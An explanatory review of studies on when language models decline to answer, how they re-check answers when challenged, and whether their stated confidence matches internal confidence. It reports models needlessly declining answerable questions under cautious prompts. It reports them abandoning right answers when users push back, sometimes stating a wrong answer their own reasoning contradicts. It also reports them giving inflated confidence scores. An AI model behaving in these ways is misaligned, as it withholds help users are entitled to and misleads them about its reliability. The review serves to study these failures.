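A model might decline because it has learned that certain topics or phrasings call for "I don't know", rather than because its confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in several stages. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 questions with four options each. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. In the new prompt, they told the model "It's better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

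The last row of this table shows what would have happened if GPT-4o had declined the same number of questions at random.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 637 | 363 | 0 | 63.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 300 | 134 | 566 | 69.1% |
| Random declining | 276 | 158 | 566 | 63.7% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o made 63% fewer mistakes but also lost more than half of its right answers, which is only slightly better than declining questions at random. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones, so the prompt is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

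GPT-4o had the information to make better choices about which questions to decline. Its output probabilities scored 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at separating right answers from wrong ones on another set of questions. If it had declined the 566 questions with the lowest probabilities, it would probably have made far fewer than 134 mistakes. The false warning about questions with no correct answer may explain some of the unnecessary caution.

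Still, GPT-4o's internal confidence, measured in the round without the fifth option, helped predict which questions it later declined. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant sources. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula above, that is how a model should behave if a wrong answer loses 3.3 points. But the switch was gradual, with a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowering the chance of declining by only about 12 percentage points.

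To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Gemma declined 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Per hundred questions, Gemma gave about 20 right answers and 14 wrong ones with the strongest push toward low confidence, compared with about 50 right and 43 wrong with the strongest push toward high confidence.

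This is good evidence that something like confidence controls the decision, but the test is partly circular. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to decline. A pattern derived from that gap may partly represent the choice to decline itself. If so, strengthening it would obviously reduce declining. The GPT-4o results don't have this problem, because they use confidence measured before the model had the option to decline, but they show only a correlation. Together, the experiments make it likely that models have at least a crude form of the ability Goldberg's argument depends on.

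### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If "be factual" is too vague, the user could state how confident the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this in benchmarks by telling the model how each question will be scored. A prompt might say that right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The prompt could instead reward declining. If a right answer earns full credit, declining earns 75% credit and a wrong answer earns none, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

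The test of the reward version used four reasoning models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The first three columns below follow from the published scores for plain questions. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score, plain question | Net score, 50% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
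| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they knew the rule, and with one exception they declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But they still declined too few. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. At 75%, a negative score means more than one wrong answer for every three right ones.

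The improvement seems to come from declining questions rather than from giving better answers. The clearest evidence comes from adding a sentence to the prompt that told models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit. Accuracy barely changed for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, which were already answering nearly everything. It rose from 37% to 46% for Claude, which had been declining a third of the questions and so had room to replace refusals with guesses.

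A model that declines many questions can lose few correct answers or many. On plain questions, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it declined only 1.5%. Accuracy rose to 21.8%, but wrong answers rose to 76.7%. It got fewer than one in ten of the additional questions right, so its original refusals were very well chosen. GPT-4o, by contrast, would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined under the cautious prompt. The comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-4o, because its questions offered four options and even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

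Kumaran and colleagues also gave models explicit thresholds, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The prompt told the model to estimate its chance of being right without writing the estimate down, and to answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. GPT-4o declined more at higher thresholds, and the answers it did give were more accurate. But it was far too cautious. According to the researchers' fitted model, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline when the stated threshold is

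*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, although a model that followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80%. If the user states a threshold of 75%, GPT-4o needs a confidence of about 96% before it becomes more likely to answer than to decline.

That is the opposite of the SimpleQA test, where the models answered too often. One possible reason is that this prompt describes declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which makes declining more appealing. The models, question formats and measures of confidence also differ, so there's no single correction a user could apply, such as always asking for a higher threshold than they want.

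The wording can also determine whether the instruction works. The prompt that made GPT-4o so cautious had hardly any effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should decline all of them. They used the paraphrase that did best by this measure, so the results for Gemma reflect a well-chosen prompt. A user who writes only one version of the instruction could easily choose one that doesn't work.

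### Questions with no answer

Those experiments used questions that have answers. People also ask questions that leave out essential information or rest on a false assumption, and even a model that knows everything should not give these a plain answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test how models respond to such questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

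In a test of 20 models, the more accurate ones weren't reliably better at declining questions. Training a model to reason made it worse at declining. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B declined 71% of the questions it should have declined, while s1.1, a version of the same model with added reasoning training, declined only 43%, though accuracy on answerable questions rose from 75% to 80%. The reasoning models' working often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. This suggests that a model must both detect a problem and have a reason to act on it.

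A system prompt can supply that reason. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that describes when a model should not answer directly, and it increased correct abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. They report no significant drop in precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, so the models don't seem to have started declining everything.

This result is complicated by the benchmark's broad definition of abstention, which includes asking for clarification, expressing enough uncertainty or correcting a false assumption. If someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the reply "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention. Correcting the assumption makes the answer better by any normal standard, while adding a caveat may only change its tone. The improvement therefore combines effects that matter to users in different ways.

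A small language model scores the replies, and its instructions include the label saying whether each question warranted an abstention. The label might make the model less likely to count a hedged reply to an answerable question as an abstention, which could hide some unnecessary caution. The model's scores matched people's on 88% of a sample of replies, which is decent but leaves room for such a bias.

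Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested three prompts on 553 science, engineering and medical questions about images. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for instance by masking part of the image or rewriting the question. The standard prompt allowed models to abstain. The strongly worded prompt pressed them to abstain and stated consequences for wrong answers. The third added a request for a confidence score from 1 to 5 to the standard prompt.

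| Model | Prompt | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strongly worded | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard, with score | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5 | Standard | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | Strongly worded | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | Standard, with score | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Standard | 50.0% | 4.0% |
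| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Strongly worded | 47.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Standard, with score | 49.0% | 8.3% |

Merely permitting the models to abstain had almost no effect. The strong wording had a large effect, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only one percentage point for Claude and by 6.5 points for GPT-5. The published rates imply that with the strong wording Claude needlessly declined about 5% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 about 11%. No model became more accurate, so all of the benefit came from declining. Even with the strong wording, every model answered more than half of the questions that had no answer.

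Asking GPT-5 for a score made it decline eight times as many unanswerable questions, a surprisingly large effect. The models in this experiment were free to decline, whereas in the experiments that found little change in accuracy they mostly had to choose an answer. Perhaps rating an answer makes a model more likely to detect that evidence is missing, and it then declines if the prompt allows. The increase could also be a measurement error. The researchers counted a reply as declining if it contained any of a wide range of set phrases, and a model explaining a low score might use one of them while still giving an answer. Reading the replies would help show which explanation is right.

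More forceful methods can reduce accuracy on answerable questions much more. When a second agent checked Claude's answers and could overrule them, the system declined 83% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 38% of the answerable ones correctly.

### Zero hallucinations

A few small or one-sided tests showed larger effects. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026), Hintsanen gave three older OpenAI models 50 items and instructed them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Hintsanen counted an answer as a hallucination whenever the model should have abstained. The instruction cut the hallucination rate from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, and from 50% to 6% for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

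Only 10 of the 50 items were answerable. The rest lacked the necessary information, contained conflicting sources or pressed the model to answer without evidence. A program that always abstained would have scored 80% with no hallucinations. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten answerable items, which is the reported 10% rate of needless abstention. With so few items, the true rate could be anything from below 1% to about 45%.

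The instruction changed the models' behaviour. When two sources disagreed, GPT-4o-mini picked a side in all ten cases without the instruction and in none with it. This is an improvement for anyone who would rather hear about the conflict, but it came entirely from declining to pick a side. The instruction didn't produce any additional right answers.

Hintsanen also ran a test with 100 general questions and no source text. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o abstained on all 100 when instructed to, while GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. But Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. A chatbot with this instruction would be useless to someone who asks general questions without attaching documents.

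In a similar case involving robots, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested planning models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup or fetching "my favorite drink" when several drinks are on the table. The researchers tried defensive prompts and worked examples, and the best method raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's abstention rate from a default of 16.5% to 93.6%. Since abstention is always correct on this benchmark, a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. The result shows that prompts can make a planner much more cautious, but not how often the more cautious planner refuses instructions it should carry out.

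### How often current models guess

A factuality instruction can achieve more with a model that guesses often, and leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The rates already given for Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Argon (4%) are much lower. An instruction to decline when unsure could therefore reduce Astra's guessing much more than Argon's, and might mostly cause Argon to withhold right answers.

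The wording of a prompt can change these rates substantially. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini guessed on about 25% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly when Kalai and colleagues asked plain questions, and on 98% when they told it to make its best guess. That increase, from adding a sentence or two to the prompt, is larger than the difference between Astra and Argon. Getting models to guess less seems to be harder. Even with a stated threshold of 90%, the four larger models in that study guessed too often to beat a model that never answers.

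## Re-checking: when a self-assessment leads to a different answer

A model that declines more questions may make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't get more answers right. Re-checking can reduce mistakes and increase the number of right answers. In case C of the worked example, the model corrected six wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong.

A model's rating of its own reliability can change its answer only if someone or something acts on the rating. A user might ask "Are you sure?", and the model answers again. A prompt might include an instruction to review the draft and rewrite it. Or a program might collect several answers and use their scores to pick one. Each of these methods can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

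### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a model has accuracy *a*, and re-checking repairs a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Then

new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

Take a model that is right 80% of the time, repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, yet its accuracy falls to 78%:

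0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.8 + 0.06 − 0.08 = 0.78

Re-checking raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*, or equivalently if

*f*/*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

At 80% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate for the re-check to improve accuracy. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times as high. For fixed rates, the break-even accuracy is *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 75% here. The re-check raises accuracy for models below that level and lowers it for models above. In case C, the break-even level is 87.5%.

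If the two rates stayed the same, asking repeatedly would push accuracy toward the break-even level, whether it started above or below. The model above would drop to 78% after one round and 76.8% after two. Real rates probably change between rounds, since the right answers a model keeps after the first challenge may be the ones it is less likely to change later. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the same follow-up nine times with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Accuracy fell from 31.6% to 26.8% at its lowest point with "Are you sure?", and from 31.5% to 19.1% with "You are wrong". Choosing the lowest of several turns exaggerates these drops somewhat.

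### The 2023 experiments

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced many of them to how the studies were set up. In some, a program checked each answer against the answer key and had the model try again only if the answer was wrong. This makes *b* zero, so accuracy can't fall. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but random guessing would also have corrected some of the wrong answers.

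Without the answer key, the model had to review its own answer and decide whether to keep it. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, and to 89.0% after a second. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suggest that the review prompt can bias a model toward another option, especially when the wrong options look relevant.

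Some other gains came from review prompts that explained the task better than the original prompt did. In one writing task, an earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

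| Follow-up | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

"I don't think so" conveys that the user disagrees but gives no information about the question. Adding it nearly tripled the loss, so much of the loss seems to come from the model changing its answers because the user disagrees.

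All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent, but not well enough to raise accuracy. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three to one. Because 88% of its original answers were right, it needed a ratio of more than seven to one to improve, and would have lost accuracy even if every wrong answer it changed had become right.

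### Whether newer models do better

Asking a model to re-check its answers can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and maths questions and followed up with "Are you sure?" Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 wrong answers and abandoned 2 right ones, which raised its total from 169 to 174. Another model corrected 6 and abandoned 72, and its total fell from 133 to 67. A user who finds the question helpful with one chatbot could therefore lose about half of the right answers by asking it of another.

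*MatSciBench* (2025) tested self-correction on materials science questions, using five models that answer immediately. Re-checking made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, lowering accuracy by 2.1%. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. Accuracy fell most on easy questions (2.6%) and least on hard ones (1.1%), as the formula would predict, because the models had more right answers to lose on easy questions.

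Strong models also make mistakes that are harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired only 16.7% of its errors, while weaker GPT-3.5 and Claude models repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. At the DeepSeek model's rates, re-checking improves accuracy only if it turns fewer than about 1.1% of the right answers into wrong ones.

The same experiments found that detecting an error and repairing it are largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but repaired only 26.8%. The Claude model detected 10.1% and repaired 29.1%, so many of its repairs must have come from answering again rather than from finding the error. So even if a user gets a model to detect a wrong answer, it may be unable to produce a better one.

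Reasoning models seem better at keeping right answers under pressure. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine of them a series of eight follow-ups, including insults, appeals to expertise and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer at some point on only 33 of the 578 questions it had first answered correctly. Claude 4.5, the exception, did so on 347 of 664, although it had the highest initial accuracy. Because the researchers challenged only right answers, the experiment doesn't measure how often follow-ups lead a model to correct a wrong one, so it can't show whether overall accuracy would rise or fall.

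A model can change its answer without changing its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that reasoning models under sustained pressure sometimes work out the right answer on the scratchpad and then state a wrong one. This happened in about half of the cases where a right answer turned wrong. With reasoning switched off, the comparable figure was 11% to 15%. When the scratchpad has the right answer, the re-check succeeded and the model gave in to the user anyway, so asking for more reasoning may not help.

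### Reflecting in the same reply

A user can also ask for the answer, the score and the re-check in one prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4 turbo in *Evaluating Large Language Models Through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*. Step 1 of their prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score. Step 2 told the model to keep thinking, reflect on its first answer, and give an answer and score again.

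| Questions | Accuracy, step 1 | Accuracy, step 2 | Mean confidence, step 1 | Mean confidence, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English grammar | 91.1% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| Chinese law | 33.4% | 33.6% | 84.9% | 92.0% |

After reflecting, the model answered about eight or nine more questions correctly on each test, out of 1,645 and 3,180. Zhao and colleagues say these results show that the model can correct itself, but the main effect of reflecting was to raise its stated confidence by seven or eight points. Stated confidence rose even on the law questions, where two in three answers were wrong.

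The researchers also tried prompts with a third step that suggested a randomly chosen answer. With the bluntest wording, accuracy on the law questions fell from 38.5% at the first step to 34.7% at the third, while mean confidence rose from 80% to 94%. A user who takes the higher confidence score as a sign that the model has checked its work would be misled.

In these prompts, the model could read all the steps, including any suggested answer, before it wrote its first answer. When step 3 suggested the correct answer, accuracy on the law questions was already 74% at step 1, compared with 33% without a suggestion. The step 1 answer therefore doesn't show how the model would have answered without the later steps. A researcher can measure what a re-check adds by sending it as a separate message or by comparing the final answers with those from a plain prompt.

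Reflection can also target the confidence score. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, had a model rate conversations between users and a chatbot. For every possible rating, the model gave initial feedback, looked for errors in its reasoning, and then estimated the probability that the rating was correct. On a private set of 314 conversations, reflection improved discrimination from 0.591 to 0.697 but increased calibration error from 0.169 to 0.301. A separate mathematical adjustment then brought calibration error back down to 0.175 and raised discrimination to 0.740.

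The method picks the rating with the highest score, so reflection could have changed the ratings themselves. But the study's four measures don't include accuracy, so they don't show whether the model chose the right rating more often.

### When the earlier answer stays in the conversation

Another disadvantage of re-checking in the same chat is that the model reads its earlier answer as part of the prompt. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) isolated this effect in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They collected questions that four open models had answered wrongly from memory, then asked the questions again with various passages of text. In some runs, the conversation included the model's own wrong answer as a confident earlier reply ("The answer is…"). In others, a user insisted on that answer and asked the model to confirm it.

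When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, the best response was usually to decline to answer. The confident earlier reply lowered the abstention rate of Google's Gemma by 31.9 percentage points. The insisting user barely changed Gemma's rate, but raised the rate by 41.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. A fourth model, Nemotron, almost never abstained under any condition.

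The speaker and the wording changed together, so Pagadala and colleagues warn against concluding that models trust their own earlier claims and resist a user's. The insisting user also asked for confirmation, and a reply of "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining, even if the model would have said the same to a polite request. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to put the same sentence in the model's turn and the user's, and vary the request for confirmation on its own.

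The result for Gemma doesn't depend on that comparison. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when no earlier answer was present, but it repeated its confident wrong answer on 160 of them when that answer was in the conversation. A user who wants a second opinion may therefore do better to ask the question again in a new chat, without the earlier answer, than to ask "Are you sure?" in the old one.

### New evidence and easier checks

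In the same experiment, re-checking worked much better when the model had new information to check against. Given passages that contained the answer, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss correctly answered 93% to 95% of the questions they had previously got wrong, even with their confident wrong reply still in the conversation. In the formula, that is an *f* above 0.9, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is common when a model rereads its own work. Nemotron answered only 57% correctly, compared with 73% when its earlier answer was absent. The study included only questions that the models had first answered wrongly, so it doesn't show how often new passages would lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

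A model that can search may still not open the source it needs. Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves and placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. Each model opened a decisive source in fewer than half of these runs. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. But even when given the decisive passage at the start, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and gave no answer. In a smaller test without search, simply telling models to verify the earlier answer didn't consistently help.

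Re-checking can also work without new evidence if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares a logic task called SAT with difficult reasoning puzzles and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In SAT, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a long formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but anyone can check one by substituting the values. The repair and spoiling rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

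| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice puzzles | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice puzzles | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
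| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

On SAT, both models corrected most of their errors and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. Claude's changes on Humanity's Last Exam look more like inconsistency than correction. After the re-check, it was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had first answered wrong, so the second answer depended only weakly on whether the first was correct. Accuracy still rose slightly because the model had few correct answers to lose. A small net gain on very hard questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

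The tasks also differ in how the model re-checked its answers. For SAT, it revised its answer directly, while for the other two tasks it first wrote a critique, which may have caused some of the spoiling. Comparisons within the reasoning puzzles avoid this problem. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers to each type of puzzle can be verified, and the types rated easier to verify gained more from re-checking (a rank correlation of 0.65). Types that required more reasoning also gained more (0.54). Film recommendation, which scored low on both, showed little or no gain.

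A request to re-check is more useful when it names a specific check. "Substitute your solution back into the equation" and "find the sentence in the document that supports this claim" both give the model an easier task than the original question, but "Are you sure?" does not. For a fact recalled from memory, such as a birthday, there may be no easier check unless the model can look it up.

### Choosing among several answers

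Scores can also improve accuracy without rewriting, if a program uses them to choose among answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-nano on the eight classification tasks from their main study. They collected 16 replies to each question and combined them in three ways. Plain voting gave every reply one vote. In the second method, the model described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and its reply counted for 3, 2 or 1 votes. In the third, it gave a score from 0 to 10, which became the reply's number of votes.

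| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 73.1% |
| Three confidence levels | 75.3% |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

Suppose nine of the 16 replies give answer A with a score of 5, and seven give answer B with a score of 8. Plain voting picks A by nine votes to seven. Weighted voting picks B, by 56 to 45. If B is correct, weighting corrects the final answer without changing any individual reply. This works only if replies with the right answer tend to get higher scores than competing replies to the same question. If every reply scored 9, the result would be the same as with plain voting.

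A chatbot user who asks for one answer and a score gets none of this benefit, because there is no other answer to choose, whether the score is 2 or 9. To benefit, the user would have to ask the question several times and compare the replies, or use software that does this.

Much of the benefit may not require stated scores. Voting picks the most common of several answers, so it relies on agreement among them, which is a form of internal confidence. Huang and colleagues found that voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems from 76.7% with one reply to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. When copies of the model debated their answers instead, nine replies gave only 83.0%. A re-check that takes several replies should therefore be compared with a vote among the same number of replies, as well as with a single answer.

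The extra 5.2 points from numeric scores in Zhang's test are also less certain than they look. The prompt for plain voting didn't ask for confidence, so the three methods used different prompts and different sets of replies. Some of the gain could come from better replies rather than the weights. Removing the request for a score made no reliable difference to accuracy in the main study, but that study didn't include GPT-4.1-nano. Counting the same scored replies with and without weights would isolate the effect of the weights, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. They describe the test as small and illustrative.

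## Faithfulness: whether the stated score reflects the model's own uncertainty

People who ask a model how confident it is usually want to know whether it is guessing. They could tell from a faithful score, because it would match the model's internal confidence. Whether the answer is right is a separate question, as two cases show.

A confidence score is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with a probability of 97%, repeats that answer whenever someone asks again, and outputs "Confidence: 97%". The score is faithful even though the answer is wrong. If a model instead correctly dates a treaty to 1648 with a probability of 52%, gives 1658 almost as often, and outputs "Confidence: 95%", the score is unfaithful because the model was almost as likely to give the other date.

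Scores can also be calibrated without being faithful, or the reverse, across a set of answers. If a model has an internal confidence of 95% in each of 100 answers, writes 95% beside each and gets 60 right, its scores are perfectly faithful but badly calibrated. If its internal confidence were instead 50%, and it still wrote 95% and got 95 right, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but unfaithful. Faithful scores can therefore help users identify guesses, but not mistakes made with high internal confidence.

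Words can be unfaithful too, as when a model writes "definitely 1648" about the coin toss. Yona, Aharoni and Geva examined in 2024 whether models' hedging reflects their intrinsic uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues cite their work as a forerunner. Most of the evidence concerns numbers or fixed categories, because numbers are easier than words to compare with a probability.

### Two ways to measure internal confidence

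For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure of the model's own uncertainty is the probability it gave the option it chose. If that probability is 70%, a stated score of 9 out of 10 is 20 percentage points too high.

For free text, researchers sample several replies, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies spread across different meanings. In its simplest form,

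semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of replies in each group. If five replies all agree, the entropy is 0. If three say 1648, one says 1658 and one says 1684, it is about 0.95, and if all five differ, it is about 1.61. Higher entropy means lower confidence. Because entropy isn't a percentage, it can show whether stated scores rise and fall with internal confidence, but not whether they are too high.

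Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is the model's true uncertainty. Kim and Kang measured the same answers with and without a request for a score, and found that the probability of an answer depends on the wording of the prompt. Semantic entropy depends on how many replies the researchers sample and how they group them. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still give five matching replies 59% of the time, and its measured entropy will then be 0.

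A reasoning model's uncertainty is even harder to measure. The model may reach an answer in its scratchpad before it writes the final answer, so the final answer can have a probability near 100% even if the scratchpad was full of doubt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* treats the answer's probability as only a partial measure of uncertainty for these models, and says researchers haven't agreed on a better one.

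The answer's probability and entropy don't always agree as measures of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the stated confidence of one 14-billion-parameter model, using eight tasks and two prompts. Stated confidence correlated positively with the answer's probability in 15 of 16 comparisons, but its correlation with low entropy was generally weaker and often negative. The two sets of correlations aren't fully comparable, because for entropy they averaged the model's scores for every option, including those it would have rejected.

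Some scores look incoherent even without measuring anything inside the model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that reports 90% confidence that a man was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. Those add up to 180%, so they can't both be probabilities the model holds at once. The researchers suspect suggestibility, meaning that an uncertain model tends to accept a claim because the prompt contains it. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a similar case from earlier research, in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and, in a second sample, a different answer with 95%.

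### How closely scores follow internal confidence

Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models and found that, on individual questions, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability the model assigned to its answer averaged only .135. A correlation is 1 if two quantities rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no such relationship. At .135, stated confidence accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that probability.

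The correlation was much stronger, at .483, when the researchers averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, largely because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher averages on both measures than base models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was −.005. A user with a single answer needs the question-by-question relationship, because averages can't show whether that answer is a guess.

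A model's stated scores can be close to its internal confidence and still correlate poorly with it. Suppose a model is at least 99% sure of every answer and writes 10 out of 10 each time. Its scores are nearly accurate, but they never vary, so they can't correlate with its internal confidence. Instruction-tuned models often come close to this, with high stated and internal confidence. But this can't fully explain the low correlation, since their stated and internal confidence were also further apart than those of base models.

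Score collapse, where a model gives nearly every answer the same few high scores, seems to be a large part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues found higher correlations where the stated scores varied more. For example, the correlation fell from .340 for Qwen2.5 models to .218 for the newer Qwen3 models, and the 14-billion-parameter base model's scores also became much less varied. But varied scores can still be unfaithful in some respects. If a model's internal confidence in three answers is 30%, 50% and 70% and it writes 93%, 95% and 97%, the correlation is perfect but the scores are far too high.

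On free-text questions, the correlation between stated confidence and low semantic entropy depended heavily on the task. Averaged over ten instruction-tuned models, it was about .40 for trivia and .08 for questions about a passage. These figures may be too low, because the prompts attached random confidence scores to the example answers, and a model could learn from them to give arbitrary scores.

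### Praise, criticism and a toaster

Zhang and colleagues tested whether praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks at the start of a prompt change a model's stated confidence. The praise included "You are a genius", the criticism said that earlier answers were totally wrong, and the irrelevant remarks included "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." In a separate test, they told the model to make its confidence score reflect the probabilities from its final layer.

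| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (out of 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | .266 |
| Praise | 8.81 | .130 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | .146 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | .178 |
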